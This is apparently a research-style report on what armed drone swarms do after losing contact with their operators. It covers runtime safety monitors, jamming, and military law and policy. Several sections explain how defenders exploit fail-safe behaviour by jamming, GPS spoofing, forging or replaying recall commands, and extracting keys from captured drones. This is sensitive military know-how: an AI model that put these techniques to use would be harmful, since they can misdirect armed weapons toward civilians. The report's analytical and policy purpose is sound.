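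The July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia may have involved several copies of the same targeting software. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising The New York Times, reports that the drone that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, so a stop order sent during the flight could not have reached the drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks.

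The published accounts describe what the drones would attack but don't mention any check for people nearby. Such a check might have stopped an attack on a petrol station with people standing outside. It would not necessarily have prevented these deaths, because a drone that breaks off its attack can still crash with a live warhead.

### Small programs that override a complex one

Engineers can't fully verify the behaviour of a large recognition network, but they can limit it with a runtime monitor, a much smaller program that checks the system while it operates. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, and the monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when it detects that continuing may be unsafe (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). The hardware monitor in Giacomossi and colleagues' rescue swarm works on a similar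 principle.

The boundary check on an armed drone suits this design because the monitor needs only the position estimate, the speed and a map of the permitted area. Engineers could prove that if the position error stays below 50 m and the drone can always turn within 75 m, a monitor that acts 125 m inside the boundary will keep the drone from crossing it. The proof does not depend on the recognition software, so it holds even if that software scores a target outside the boundary at 0.99.

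The guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that let the complex controller act only while its safety conditions hold. If jamming pushes the position error to 300 m and the monitor doesn't detect the change, the drone can leave the permitted area even though the program has no bugs. The simpler controller must also fall back on one of the default actions already described, all of which carry some risk.

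A monitor can check that the person detector is running, that there is enough light and that no alarm is active, but it can't prove that a street is empty, because the evidence about people still comes from the detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of verifiable monitors a major bottleneck and proposes letting monitors use results from machine-learning software, under conditions that preserve the formal guarantees. That could reduce unnecessary stops, but a guarantee about collisions or boundaries wouldn't cover whether the software had correctly identified an ambulance.

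Another kind of monitor looks for images unlike those the software was trained on. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a 2025 paper on radar target recognition, describes a monitor that flagged most images in one set as unfamiliar even though the software still classified them accurately. The paper concludes that the method is unreliable for detecting when the software is outside its task. On a drone, such a monitor would cause many mistaken aborts, giving crews another reason to loosen it.

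According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most earlier monitors for autonomous vehicles focused on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The paper adds checks on whether a command would leave enough of the journey's budget to reach later checkpoints and avoid restricted areas. A drone could use similar checks to confirm that it can still complete its attack, but they wouldn't show whether its operators still wanted the attack to go ahead.

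### Facts that no onboard sensor can report

Some reasons to stop an attack leave no trace in anything a drone can measure. Four are especially important:

- **A ceasefire.** If the crew know before launch that a truce starts at noon, they can set the time window to close at 11:55, but they can't do this for a truce that negotiators agree while the drones are in the air.
- **Changed orders.** A commander may decide to capture a bridge instead of destroying it. The bridge still matches its stored image, and the drone is still inside its permitted area.
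- **New intelligence.** An intercepted call may reveal that the enemy is holding prisoners in the target building. A camera can't detect them through the roof.
- **A mistake in the original target file.** An analyst may have labelled a clinic as a command post, or someone may have typed the wrong coordinates. An error of 0.01 degrees in latitude moves the target by about 1.1 km.

If the target file is wrong, the checks can reinforce the mistake. If the file contains a photograph of the clinic, a drone that finds the clinic will record a high-confidence match. If the planners drew the permitted area around the wrong coordinates, the boundary check will keep the drone near those coordinates. The check for people might detect patients standing outside, but would not detect those in bed indoors.

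## How an adversary can exploit predictable fail-safe behaviour

Designers build timers, default actions and onboard checks to deal with faults and changed circumstances, but an enemy can also trigger them deliberately. If drones stop an attack whenever they lose contact, the enemy can defeat a whole swarm with a jammer, without shooting any down.

### Why both sides' choices favour drones that continue

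Suppose a commander launches 100 attacks like the twenty-drone example. In three of them, something happens after minute six that makes the strike wrong, such as a bus stopping beside the target. The operator calls off all three in time if the link works, but can't call off any under jamming, when the result depends on the default action.

| Default on losing contact | Enemy does not jam | Enemy jams |
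|---|---|---|
| Stop | 97 sound strikes, 0 wrong | 0 sound strikes, 0 wrong |
| Continue | 97 sound strikes, 0 wrong | 97 sound strikes, 3 wrong |

The default matters only under jamming, because the drones never use it otherwise. When the drones are jammed, a commander who has chosen "stop" gives up 97 sound strikes to prevent three wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong strike is more than about 32 times the benefit of a sound one.

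The defender's best choice depends on what the drones do by default when they lose the link. If they stop, jamming saves every target. If they continue, jamming saves none and lets three strikes go ahead that the operator would have called off, probably harming the defender's own civilians. A defender who knew that the drones would continue would therefore do better not to jam. But defenders rarely know this, and the same jammer also stops piloted drones, so they usually have good reason to jam. An attacker who expects jamming then has good reason to choose "continue". These choices are sensible for each side, but together they form the only combination in the table that produces wrong strikes.

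An enemy can also make a cautious default waste far more attacks in war than it did in trials. If one flight in ten loses its link by accident, aborting whenever the link is lost wastes about ten attacks in a hundred. Once the enemy notices that jamming turns the drones back, it will try to jam all hundred.

An attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 shows what can happen when a defender jams drones that continue attacking after they lose their link. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) cites the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, who says one system over the city blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control, so the Russian drones chose targets with their onboard systems and struck essentially "anywhere". The 29 jet-powered drones killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German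 embassy. Beskrestnov says Shahed-type drones that lose remote guidance normally search for a target until their fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different program that day. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* relays the same account, which comes from one official on the day of the attack. Neither article suggests that Russian operators would have called off any of these strikes if they had kept the link.

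### Making drones turn back

If a drone is programmed to return when it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can in effect recall it. An enemy doesn't need to break any codes to do this, because designers can require a valid code for a recall sent by radio but not for a loss of signal.

A Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" told Laichter and Moroziuk that when the officer's unit jams Russian drones, some continue, while others fly back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit has learned which response to expect and how to use it.

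Turning back a swarm can save the target and also harm the attacker, because the returning armed drones may collide or endanger their own side's troops. The defender could also split the swarm by jamming only while part of it is in range, so that some drones return and fewer are left to attack.

### Holding drones until their power or permission runs out

Secret's unit also switches its jamming on and off. A drone that turns back under jamming moves forward again when the jamming stops, so the unit can keep it circling in one place until it runs out of fuel.

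The drones in the twenty-drone example have no spare battery, so a single 30-second detour puts the target out of reach. If they had enough battery to fly 18 km instead of 15, they would have a 3 km reserve. Each detour would use 750 m, so four would exhaust the reserve and a fifth would make the attack fail, after a total of two and a half minutes of detours.

Delay is even more effective when authorisation expires, because the enemy only needs to block renewals until the authorisation lapses. If the drones have a self-destruct timer, an enemy who can hold them in place also has some influence over where they explode.

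Burak Oktenli proposes restoring a weapon's permissions slowly after a loss of contact, which would help an enemy trying to waste the drone's time. A simpler safeguard is to count interruptions and, after the second or third, send the drone to marked empty ground. The drone's attack still fails, but it comes down where its planners chose.

### Forging or replaying a recall

A forged recall is a false order that the drone accepts as coming from its operator. Secret says the unit gives Russian drones "false commands while pretending to be the original operator". For a time, the unit exploited a command that told a drone to reconnect to its controller. The drone would disconnect, fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

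An enemy could also record a genuine recall and retransmit it during a later attack. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the enemy can copy a message without being able to read it. The drone also has to check the order's serial number or expiry time.

An adversary gains more by forging an order to a swarm than to a lone drone, because drones in a swarm pass orders on. If each drone trusts whatever its neighbours send, one that accepts a false recall can turn back the whole swarm. Requiring each drone to check the original code for itself stops the false order at the first drone that rejects it.

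### Steering a drone with false navigation signals

A drone returning home steers toward a stored position. If false satellite signals change its calculated position, it can fly to the wrong place while its instruments show nothing unusual. Civilian GPS signals carry no encryption or proof of origin, so a receiver can't directly distinguish false signals from real ones. The military signal is encrypted, but many cheap drones can't use it.

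*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys) describes tests in which a transmitter half a mile (800 m) away made a civilian drone's receiver report that the drone was climbing, which let the team force it downward. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone this way. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) developed the idea into a method of controlling a drone in flight, and showed in simulation that false signals could lead a drone roughly in a chosen direction.

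Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) describe that simulation in *Tractor Beam* and object that its model of a drone was too simple. Real consumer drones switch to a fail-safe mode when they detect a satellite navigation error, and some then stop using satellite signals altogether. The simulated drone also kept changing direction, which would be dangerous near buildings or aircraft.

Noh and colleagues wanted a safe way to remove a drone carrying explosives from a place such as an airport. They examined the fail-safe modes of four popular consumer drones and grouped the drones by how they responded to a navigation error and what they did when the signal returned. In field experiments and software simulations, they could move all four in any direction they chose. The largest directional error was between just under 3 and just under 20 degrees, depending on the model. Over a kilometre, that would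 put a drone about 50 to 350 m off course, accurate enough to move it away from a terminal but not to land it on a chosen spot.

Some of the drones hovered when they lost the satellite signal, then resumed normal navigation as soon as they received another. This made them vulnerable because they accepted even a false signal. Engineers had designed this recovery for flights between tall buildings, where signals often drop out for harmless reasons. One model instead stayed in its fail-safe mode and ignored satellite signals after that. This protects it from further false signals, but a harmless dropout would also end its mission.

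False signals can also trigger a pre-set abort condition. Noh and colleagues cite a 2015 demonstration in which Huang and Yang made a consumer drone land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone. An armed drone with a boundary check might similarly abandon a valid attack. The opposite error is worse, because a drone could leave its permitted area without triggering the check.

All these drones were civilian. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues caution that little is known about how drones respond to false signals in real surroundings. A drone's software, cameras and other navigation aids all affect its response. The researchers also describe the difficulties of taking full control of a drone through false satellite signals alone without crashing it.

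### Iran's account of the captured RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone that the CIA was operating near the Afghan border. The aircraft was largely intact, with some damage to its underside. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of it and landed it.

An Iranian engineer gave The Christian Science Monitor a more detailed account, in which Iranian forces first jammed the aircraft's communications so that it switched to autopilot. They then fed it false positions, and it landed in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. If this is true, the aircraft's lost-link procedure was essential to its capture, because it made the drone fly home without a crew in contact who might have noticed the error.

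American officials acknowledged losing control of the drone but did not confirm this explanation. Some aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which false satellite signals can't directly affect. That makes the explanation less likely but still possible, since many aircraft use satellite positions to correct inertial drift. The aircraft's good condition isn't conclusive either, because a malfunction could also have ended in a fairly gentle landing. The University of Texas said the incident had "underscored — but not proven" the danger of spoofing, which still seems a fair judgement.

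### Diverted drones in Ukraine and the Baltic states

The war in Ukraine provides many more cases, though what happened to each drone is less certain. Euronews (2024) reports that 23 of the 105 drones Russia launched on 2 October 2024 went missing because of Ukrainian electronic warfare. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine used false coordinates to divert 95 of 188 drones on 26 November, and 43 flew into Belarus over three days that month. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports that spoofing later caused some Shaheds to land.

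Beskrestnov now says that electronic warfare cannot bring down a Shahed or direct it toward a particular area. The earlier figures may have counted drones that merely lost their way, or the drones may have changed since. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Geran drones, Russia's version of the Shahed, can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

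Ukrainian drones have also gone astray. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 that entered the country's airspace in 2026, including six that fell there (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Sytas and Golubkova reported that NATO scrambled jets on 11 November after at least four drones strayed over the Baltic states (*Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). In Latvia, a drone that crossed the border on 7 May exploded at an oil storage site, according to Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*.

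Officials and journalists disagree about how deliberate this is. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia is redirecting the drones toward NATO countries, and Latvia's foreign minister told PBS that Russian electronic warfare misdirects them. Herem is more cautious and lists route-planning mistakes as another possible cause. A drone that drifts after losing satellite navigation can leave the same track and wreckage as one steered deliberately. Herem adds that Ukraine sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in the same period, so even a small rate of accidental drift could explain 39 incursions.

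Russia can benefit from these incidents even if it did not aim the drones. Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) argues that Moscow uses them to pressure the Baltic governments. In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned of a similar danger, that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons into hitting friendly troops or an ally's civilians so that the ally restricts American use of its bases. A drone that continues with a false position is more useful to an enemy with that aim than one that turns back.

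### What authentication can and can't fix

Authenticating orders is the best defence against forged recalls, but it requires secret keys, and the enemy may recover an attack drone that carries one. If all the drones in a swarm of twenty share one key, an enemy who extracts it from a wreck can forge orders to the other nineteen. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, but the operator may then have to send twenty versions of every stop order.

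A digital signature avoids this trade-off. The operator signs with a private key that never leaves the ground station, and each drone carries only a public key to check signatures, so capturing a drone doesn't let the enemy forge orders. A common type of signature adds 512 bits to a message, which take about a fifth of a second to send over a 2.6-kilobit-per-second link. The Hoover Institution also describes quantum key distribution, which can reveal attempts to intercept a key, but its use over open-air links is still mostly experimental.

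Designers also have to decide how strictly to check a stop order. Accepting a false one wastes an attack, while rejecting a genuine one can kill people, so there is reason to accept stop orders more readily than attack orders. But every relaxation makes forgery easier, and an army that loses many attacks to false recalls may remove the recall function. Checking orders does not help against jamming, which turns drones back without sending them any order.

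### Navigation without satellites

A drone that navigates by matching the ground to stored images or by using motion sensors does not depend on a signal that an enemy could falsify. It can also compare several sources and notice when they disagree. But it still needs a response to disagreement, and if that response is to land or turn back, an enemy can stop the drone with a false signal even when the drone correctly recognises the signal as false.

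A drone that ignores satellite navigation signals and flies on needs image matching to keep its boundary check reliable. The same camera and computer make it easier for the drone to complete its attack while jammed, so using image matching to defend against capture also strengthens the case for letting a jammed drone continue.

### Varying the default or keeping it secret

Varying the drones' default response to lost communications by phase of flight limits what an enemy can gain from one jammer. But if the default near the target, where jamming is most likely, is to continue, an operator who loses the link cannot stop the attack when a late change matters most.

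A commander can also hide the default behaviour from the enemy. This works until the enemy jams a few drones and watches what they do, as Secret's unit did, or recovers the software from a wreck. Frequent changes make the default harder to learn, but they also make the crew more likely to confuse one version with another.

Randomising whether a jammed swarm stops or continues offers more protection, because the enemy can't use past attacks to predict what the next swarm will do. But this doesn't always help. If the enemy jams every attack, a swarm that stops half the time carries out half as many sound strikes, and half as many wrong ones, as a swarm that always continues. A commander who prefers continuing to stopping would then do better to continue every time.

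Randomness can do more if jamming also harms the defender. Suppose jamming all 100 attacks harms the defender as much as losing 20 targets, because it disrupts the defender's own radios and exposes the jammers. If a jammed swarm continues at random four times out of five, jamming saves only about 19 of the 97 targets, so the defender does better not to jam. The operator then keeps contact in every attack and can call off all three mistaken ones. This works only if the defender knows how often the drones continue, so complete secrecy would undermine it.

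The uncertainty also affects the swarm's own commander. If each of twenty drones decided separately, with an 80 percent chance of continuing, four would turn back on average, but any number from one to seven would be unsurprising. The commander couldn't tell troops how many armed drones to expect overhead, or judge whether the target needed a second attack. And if the remaining drones took over the targets of those that turned back, the random choice to stop might not spare anyone.

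The crew could make the random choice before launch and keep a list of the results. The commander would then know the plan, but so would everyone who had to clear the airspace or avoid the landing sites, and any of them could reveal it. After changes during the flight, the list on the ground might also no longer match the instructions on board, a risk seen in the 2017 MQ-9 loss.

### Making jamming dangerous for the jammer

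A jammer has to transmit, and its signal can reveal its position. The Hoover Institution describes swarms that could map the radio signals around them, locate jammers and avoid interference by changing their own frequencies, routes or antenna directions. Existing equipment can identify strong sources, but the more sensitive quantum receivers in the proposal are still in development.

An attacker could also use the map to destroy the jammer, as the Harpy destroys radars. The threat alone might make defenders transmit less, which would leave the operator's link open for longer. But defenders can use short bursts, cheap decoy transmitters or jammers they are willing to lose. Some jammers will be on apartment blocks, since cities need protection too. If drones that have lost contact attack a transmitter on their own, the operator can't call them off after learning that it is on a hospital roof.

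### When the defender's jamming prevents an abort

The attacker bears the main responsibility for a wrong strike, because it launches the weapon and chooses what the weapon does when it loses contact. But a defender who jams the command link may also remove the attacker's only means of stopping such a strike. If the defender has good reason to expect the drones to continue, that result is foreseeable. Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* examines how the rules on targeting apply when one state jams another's GPS-guided drones.

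How much a defender should worry depends on whether the operator would use the link to spare people. In the table, three of every 100 attacks need stopping and the operator always stops them. An enemy who deliberately attacks cities may call off almost no strikes, while an open link would help its pilots hit power stations or apartment blocks more accurately. Kyiv also has few alternatives to jamming. Beskrestnov notes that Ukraine makes its own electronic warfare systems but depends on imported missiles to shoot down Shaheds.

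A defender with strong reasons to jam can still influence where the drones come down. Noh and colleagues note that jamming can leave a drone and its explosives inside the area it threatened. Placing jammers outside a town may make drones turn back or crash over fields, though any that continue will still reach the town. Diverting drones across a border, whether Russian ones into Belarus or Ukrainian ones into Latvia, moves the danger to people who have no part in the war.

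The defender's choice to jam matters most when both sides want the attack to stop. Suppose two governments agree a ceasefire while drones are in the air. The attacker sends a recall, but the defender's jammers block it, and the drones strike during the ceasefire against the wishes of both governments. The governments could agree in advance to switch off jamming on certain frequencies when a ceasefire begins. The defender would then have to trust the attacker to use the restored link to call off the attack instead of finishing it.

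## What law and military policy require when contact is lost

No treaty sets a default action for an armed drone that has lost its link. The closest legal rule is a general duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and it dates from 1977, long before drone swarms existed. Military policies are more specific, but governments can change or waive them. UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced draft wording on deactivation, but it is not yet binding.

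### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The duty also applies if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article doesn't specify who must act, but lawyers generally apply the duty to both those who planned the attack and those carrying it out, such as a drone's operator.

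The protocol binds more than 170 states in their wars with each other, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers a similar duty part of customary law, which would bind those countries too. In the ICRC's version, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

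If the operator in the twenty-drone example learns at minute seven that the target is a clinic, the duty to cancel applies from that moment, even though the link is down. The operator must at least try, for instance by repeating the order, changing frequency or sending it through a relay. If jamming defeats every attempt, it is hard to argue that the operator has broken the law, because nothing more was possible. If the order reaches only twelve drones, the operator must keep trying to stop the other eight.

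It is harder to say whether the commander broke the law earlier, by launching drones that nobody could call off. Article 57 does not expressly require anyone to keep a working link. Armies have long fired shells and unguided rockets that no one can recall, and states do not treat those weapons as illegal for that reason. On this reading, the duty to cancel covers only attacks that someone can still stop.

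The case for a wider duty rests on Article 57(2)(a), which requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. If two drones would do the job equally well and only one can receive a stop order despite jamming, a commander who picks the other for an attack near civilians may breach that rule. Flight time also matters, because an artillery shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a swarm may search for half an hour, during which much more can become apparent.

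What the law requires depends heavily on which precautions count as feasible. Amended Protocol II, the agreement on mines, defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An army could argue that a $2,500 spool of fibre-optic cable is not a feasible precaution for a $350 drone. That argument is stronger for an attack on an isolated fuel depot than for one on a busy road.

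The law is probably best read as allowing some attacks that nobody can call off, but requiring more care before launching them. A commander who expects the link to fail six minutes into a ten-minute attack knows that no one will be able to carry out the duty to cancel during the last four minutes. The commander can check the target again just before the link fails, choose a time when fewer civilians are likely to be nearby, or set stricter abort conditions. If none of these reduces the danger enough, the commander may have to choose another weapon or give up the attack.

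Onboard checks can be part of those precautions, but they don't transfer the duty to the drone. If a camera records an ambulance and the software does not respond to it, the danger has not become apparent to any person. Investigators would have to ask whether the people who chose and tested the software took enough care.

### What the 2012 US directive required

Because the United States is not a party to the protocol, its own policy matters more than most allies' policies do. The 2012 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed or became degraded, such a weapon could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

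The rule did not require drones to stop when they lost the link. In the earlier example, they could still attack all eight approved trucks but could not look for a ninth. This corresponds to the default action "continue but take no new target", and engineers could test for it by cutting the link and watching whether the drones attacked anything else.

The rule was one of the conditions for avoiding a special review. A weapon that did not meet them could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. So even under the 2012 text, the department could have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing contact.

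The rule applied to weapons on an unmanned platform or built into one, such as a missile on a Reaper. A loitering munition, or one-way drone, is both the aircraft and the weapon, and the directive did not make clear whether it counted as a platform.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's 2023 edition dropped the rule on lost communications and changed several other passages that affect what a drone may do without contact.

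| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No separate rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep within the limits | It ends the attack or seeks operator input before continuing | It ends the attack or obtains operator input before continuing |
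| Jamming as a cause of failure | Listed | Listed |
| Meaning of minimising failure | Not defined | Reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting mission objectives |
| What testing must achieve | It must "ensure" that weapons work as intended | It must give "sufficient confidence" that they do |

The change from "seek" in 2012 to "obtain" in 2023 makes the rule stricter for a drone that is out of contact. Suppose a commander wants a search to end 30 minutes after launch, and at 29:50 a drone finds a vehicle 20 seconds away, so the strike would come ten seconds too late. Under the 2012 wording, someone might argue that the drone only had to transmit a request for permission, even with no link to receive a reply. Under the 2023 wording, it has to end the attack because it can't obtain permission.

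The 2023 text also adds a limit on area. A drone chasing a truck must break off if the truck leaves the area the commander intended, unless an operator allows it to continue.

However, both limits depend on what the commander and operator intended, so losing the link does not by itself trigger either. A commander who expects jamming may intend the drones to carry on without contact. If the drones then strike the right place at minute ten, as planned, the strike complies, even if the operator has spent three minutes trying to call them off.

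The new definition of minimising failure also rules out the argument that a weapon must never attack because not attacking carries the least risk. A drone that turned back whenever it was jammed would cause fewer unintended engagements but often fail in its mission. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, so officials have to judge how much to accept, as the commander does in the earlier model.

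The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". It is unclear whether this covers a case where an operator approves a strike on a truck, loses the link, and then decides to spare the truck before the drone hits. If only the original decision counts, a test programme could record no unintended engagements even if its operators regularly failed to stop attacks they no longer wanted.

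### What survives and what senior officials may approve

Much of the deleted rule survives in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose targets an operator chooses. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the special senior review only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. A swarm that normally waits for approval but searches for its own targets once jammed has such a mode, so it needs the review even if its crews rarely use that mode.

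| What the drones do after losing the link | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only targets the operator has selected | No special review | No special review |
| Switch to finding their own targets | Special review | Special review |
| Find their own targets from launch, with or without a link | Special review | Special review |

The deletion therefore changed less than it might seem to. It mainly made the policy less precise. The 2012 rule prohibited certain actions after a specific fault, while the 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The definition also covers homing munitions that rely on crews' procedures to make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. If such a munition loses contact and homes in on a truck other than the selected one, it may still count as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended that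 result.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the special review with a third official, who comes from research and engineering before development and from acquisition before fielding. Before development they check seven points, including whether the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. None of the seven requires a working link or the ability to recall the weapon, so the officials could approve a swarm that searches an area and attacks with no one able to stop it.

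An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those officials considered. A new kind of jamming could therefore require a swarm to be reviewed again. In Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their jammers and drones, equipment might be out of date before crews received a decision on it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition excluded the legal review of a weapon from that waiver. The 2023 edition leaves out this exclusion, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

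The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided munitions, so it probably does not apply to a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to its target. It covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming attacks, but exempts them from the special review. A swarm sent to attack something 15 km away does not qualify for that exemption.

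The directive binds the Department of Defense, including commanders in the field, but it is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September. According to Senator Gallego's office, the memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

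In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned against any rewrite of the directive that cut testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. He described the current directive as keeping weapons within geographical limits and allowing people to terminate their use. He requested answers by 26 June to six questions, covering friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians and what the United States tells its allies. None of the questions directly addresses what a weapon should do when it loses contact.

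No reissued directive has appeared in news coverage up to early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the department could have completed one without publishing it. It is therefore unknown what a new edition would require after communications are lost. Just Security argued in July for updating the existing definitions instead of overhauling them.

A new edition could weaken the remaining protection without mentioning communications. If it exempted semi-autonomous weapons that also have an autonomous mode from special review, a swarm that had never been through that review could switch to finding its own targets under jamming. If it changed "obtain" back to "seek", a drone that had run out of time might continue after asking for operator input and getting no answer.

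The department is setting up a command to buy and use drones on a much larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The department plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

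The command is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of an army or navy. Under the 2023 directive, the bodies that develop an autonomous weapon must submit it for senior review, and combatant commanders must use it only as approved. A command that both acquires drones and directs their use could have both duties. The mission statement Vincent quotes emphasises speed, scale and low cost, and does not mention human control. The directive would still apply, so the statement does not prove that the rules will be looser, but it shows the pressure officials are under as they rewrite the directive.

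### British and NATO policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. A British swarm that kept operating under jamming could therefore comply with the policy if its preset limits suited the situation. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so the protocol's duty to cancel an attack applies to British forces whatever the policy allows.

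NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The US directive has a principle with the same name and very similar wording. NATO's principles are a political commitment, and each ally makes its own rules for its weapons.

Article 57 gives broader grounds for stopping an attack than unintended behaviour. Turning toward the wrong village is unintended behaviour, and an onboard monitor might catch it. But if the operator learns that the correct target building is full of prisoners, a drone that goes on to strike it is working as designed, so even an excellent shutdown for faults might not let the operator stop the attack.

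### What the UN draft allows in place of a stop order

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on elements of a possible international agreement. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose Amended Protocol II contains the mine rules. Decisions there need consensus, so a single country can block them.

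Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025), states should ensure that people can deactivate lethal autonomous weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to self-destruct, self-deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" would let a state choose either approach, so a drone with a self-destruct timer and no radio receiver would meet the clause even though no one could call it off.

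The draft doesn't specify when the mechanism must work. If the drones in the twenty-drone example had timers set for 40 minutes, they would satisfy the wording on self-destruction and still strike their target at minute ten. Like the timers in mines, these would only limit the danger afterwards. A clause meant to stop mistaken attacks would need to define "timely" in relation to the last abort point.

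Other clauses say that before launch, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. The weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. A jammed swarm that widened its own search area after finding nothing would go against that wording, but one that divided targets among its drones within its original limits probably would not.

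The draft also prohibits using these weapons if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. For a swarm likely to lose contact, this prohibition could matter more than the deactivation clause. The commander would have to be able to predict what the swarm would do on its own, including if jamming split it into groups.

### The limits the ICRC wants

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. It has also recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on their use where civilians are present. These recommendations do not bind governments.

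The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds two proposals that would reduce the harm an unreachable weapon could do. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier can surrender within seconds, and an operator can't alert a drone that has lost its link.

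The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target when the drones take off but not when they arrive. A tank's status is much less likely to change, so old information about it is less dangerous. Earlier drafts at the UN talks contained such a restriction, but the draft of July 2026 did not.

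The restriction would help with only some late changes, since civilians can still gather beside a tank. It would also apply only to autonomous weapons. If an operator marked the bus at minute six, just before losing contact, the drones would be semi-autonomous under the US definition and probably outside the restriction, but they would still hit the same bus using the same out-of-date information.

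### The text adopted in September

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of" identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system. This wording could include a swarm whose operator normally approves every strike, if the drones can attack on their own once the link fails.

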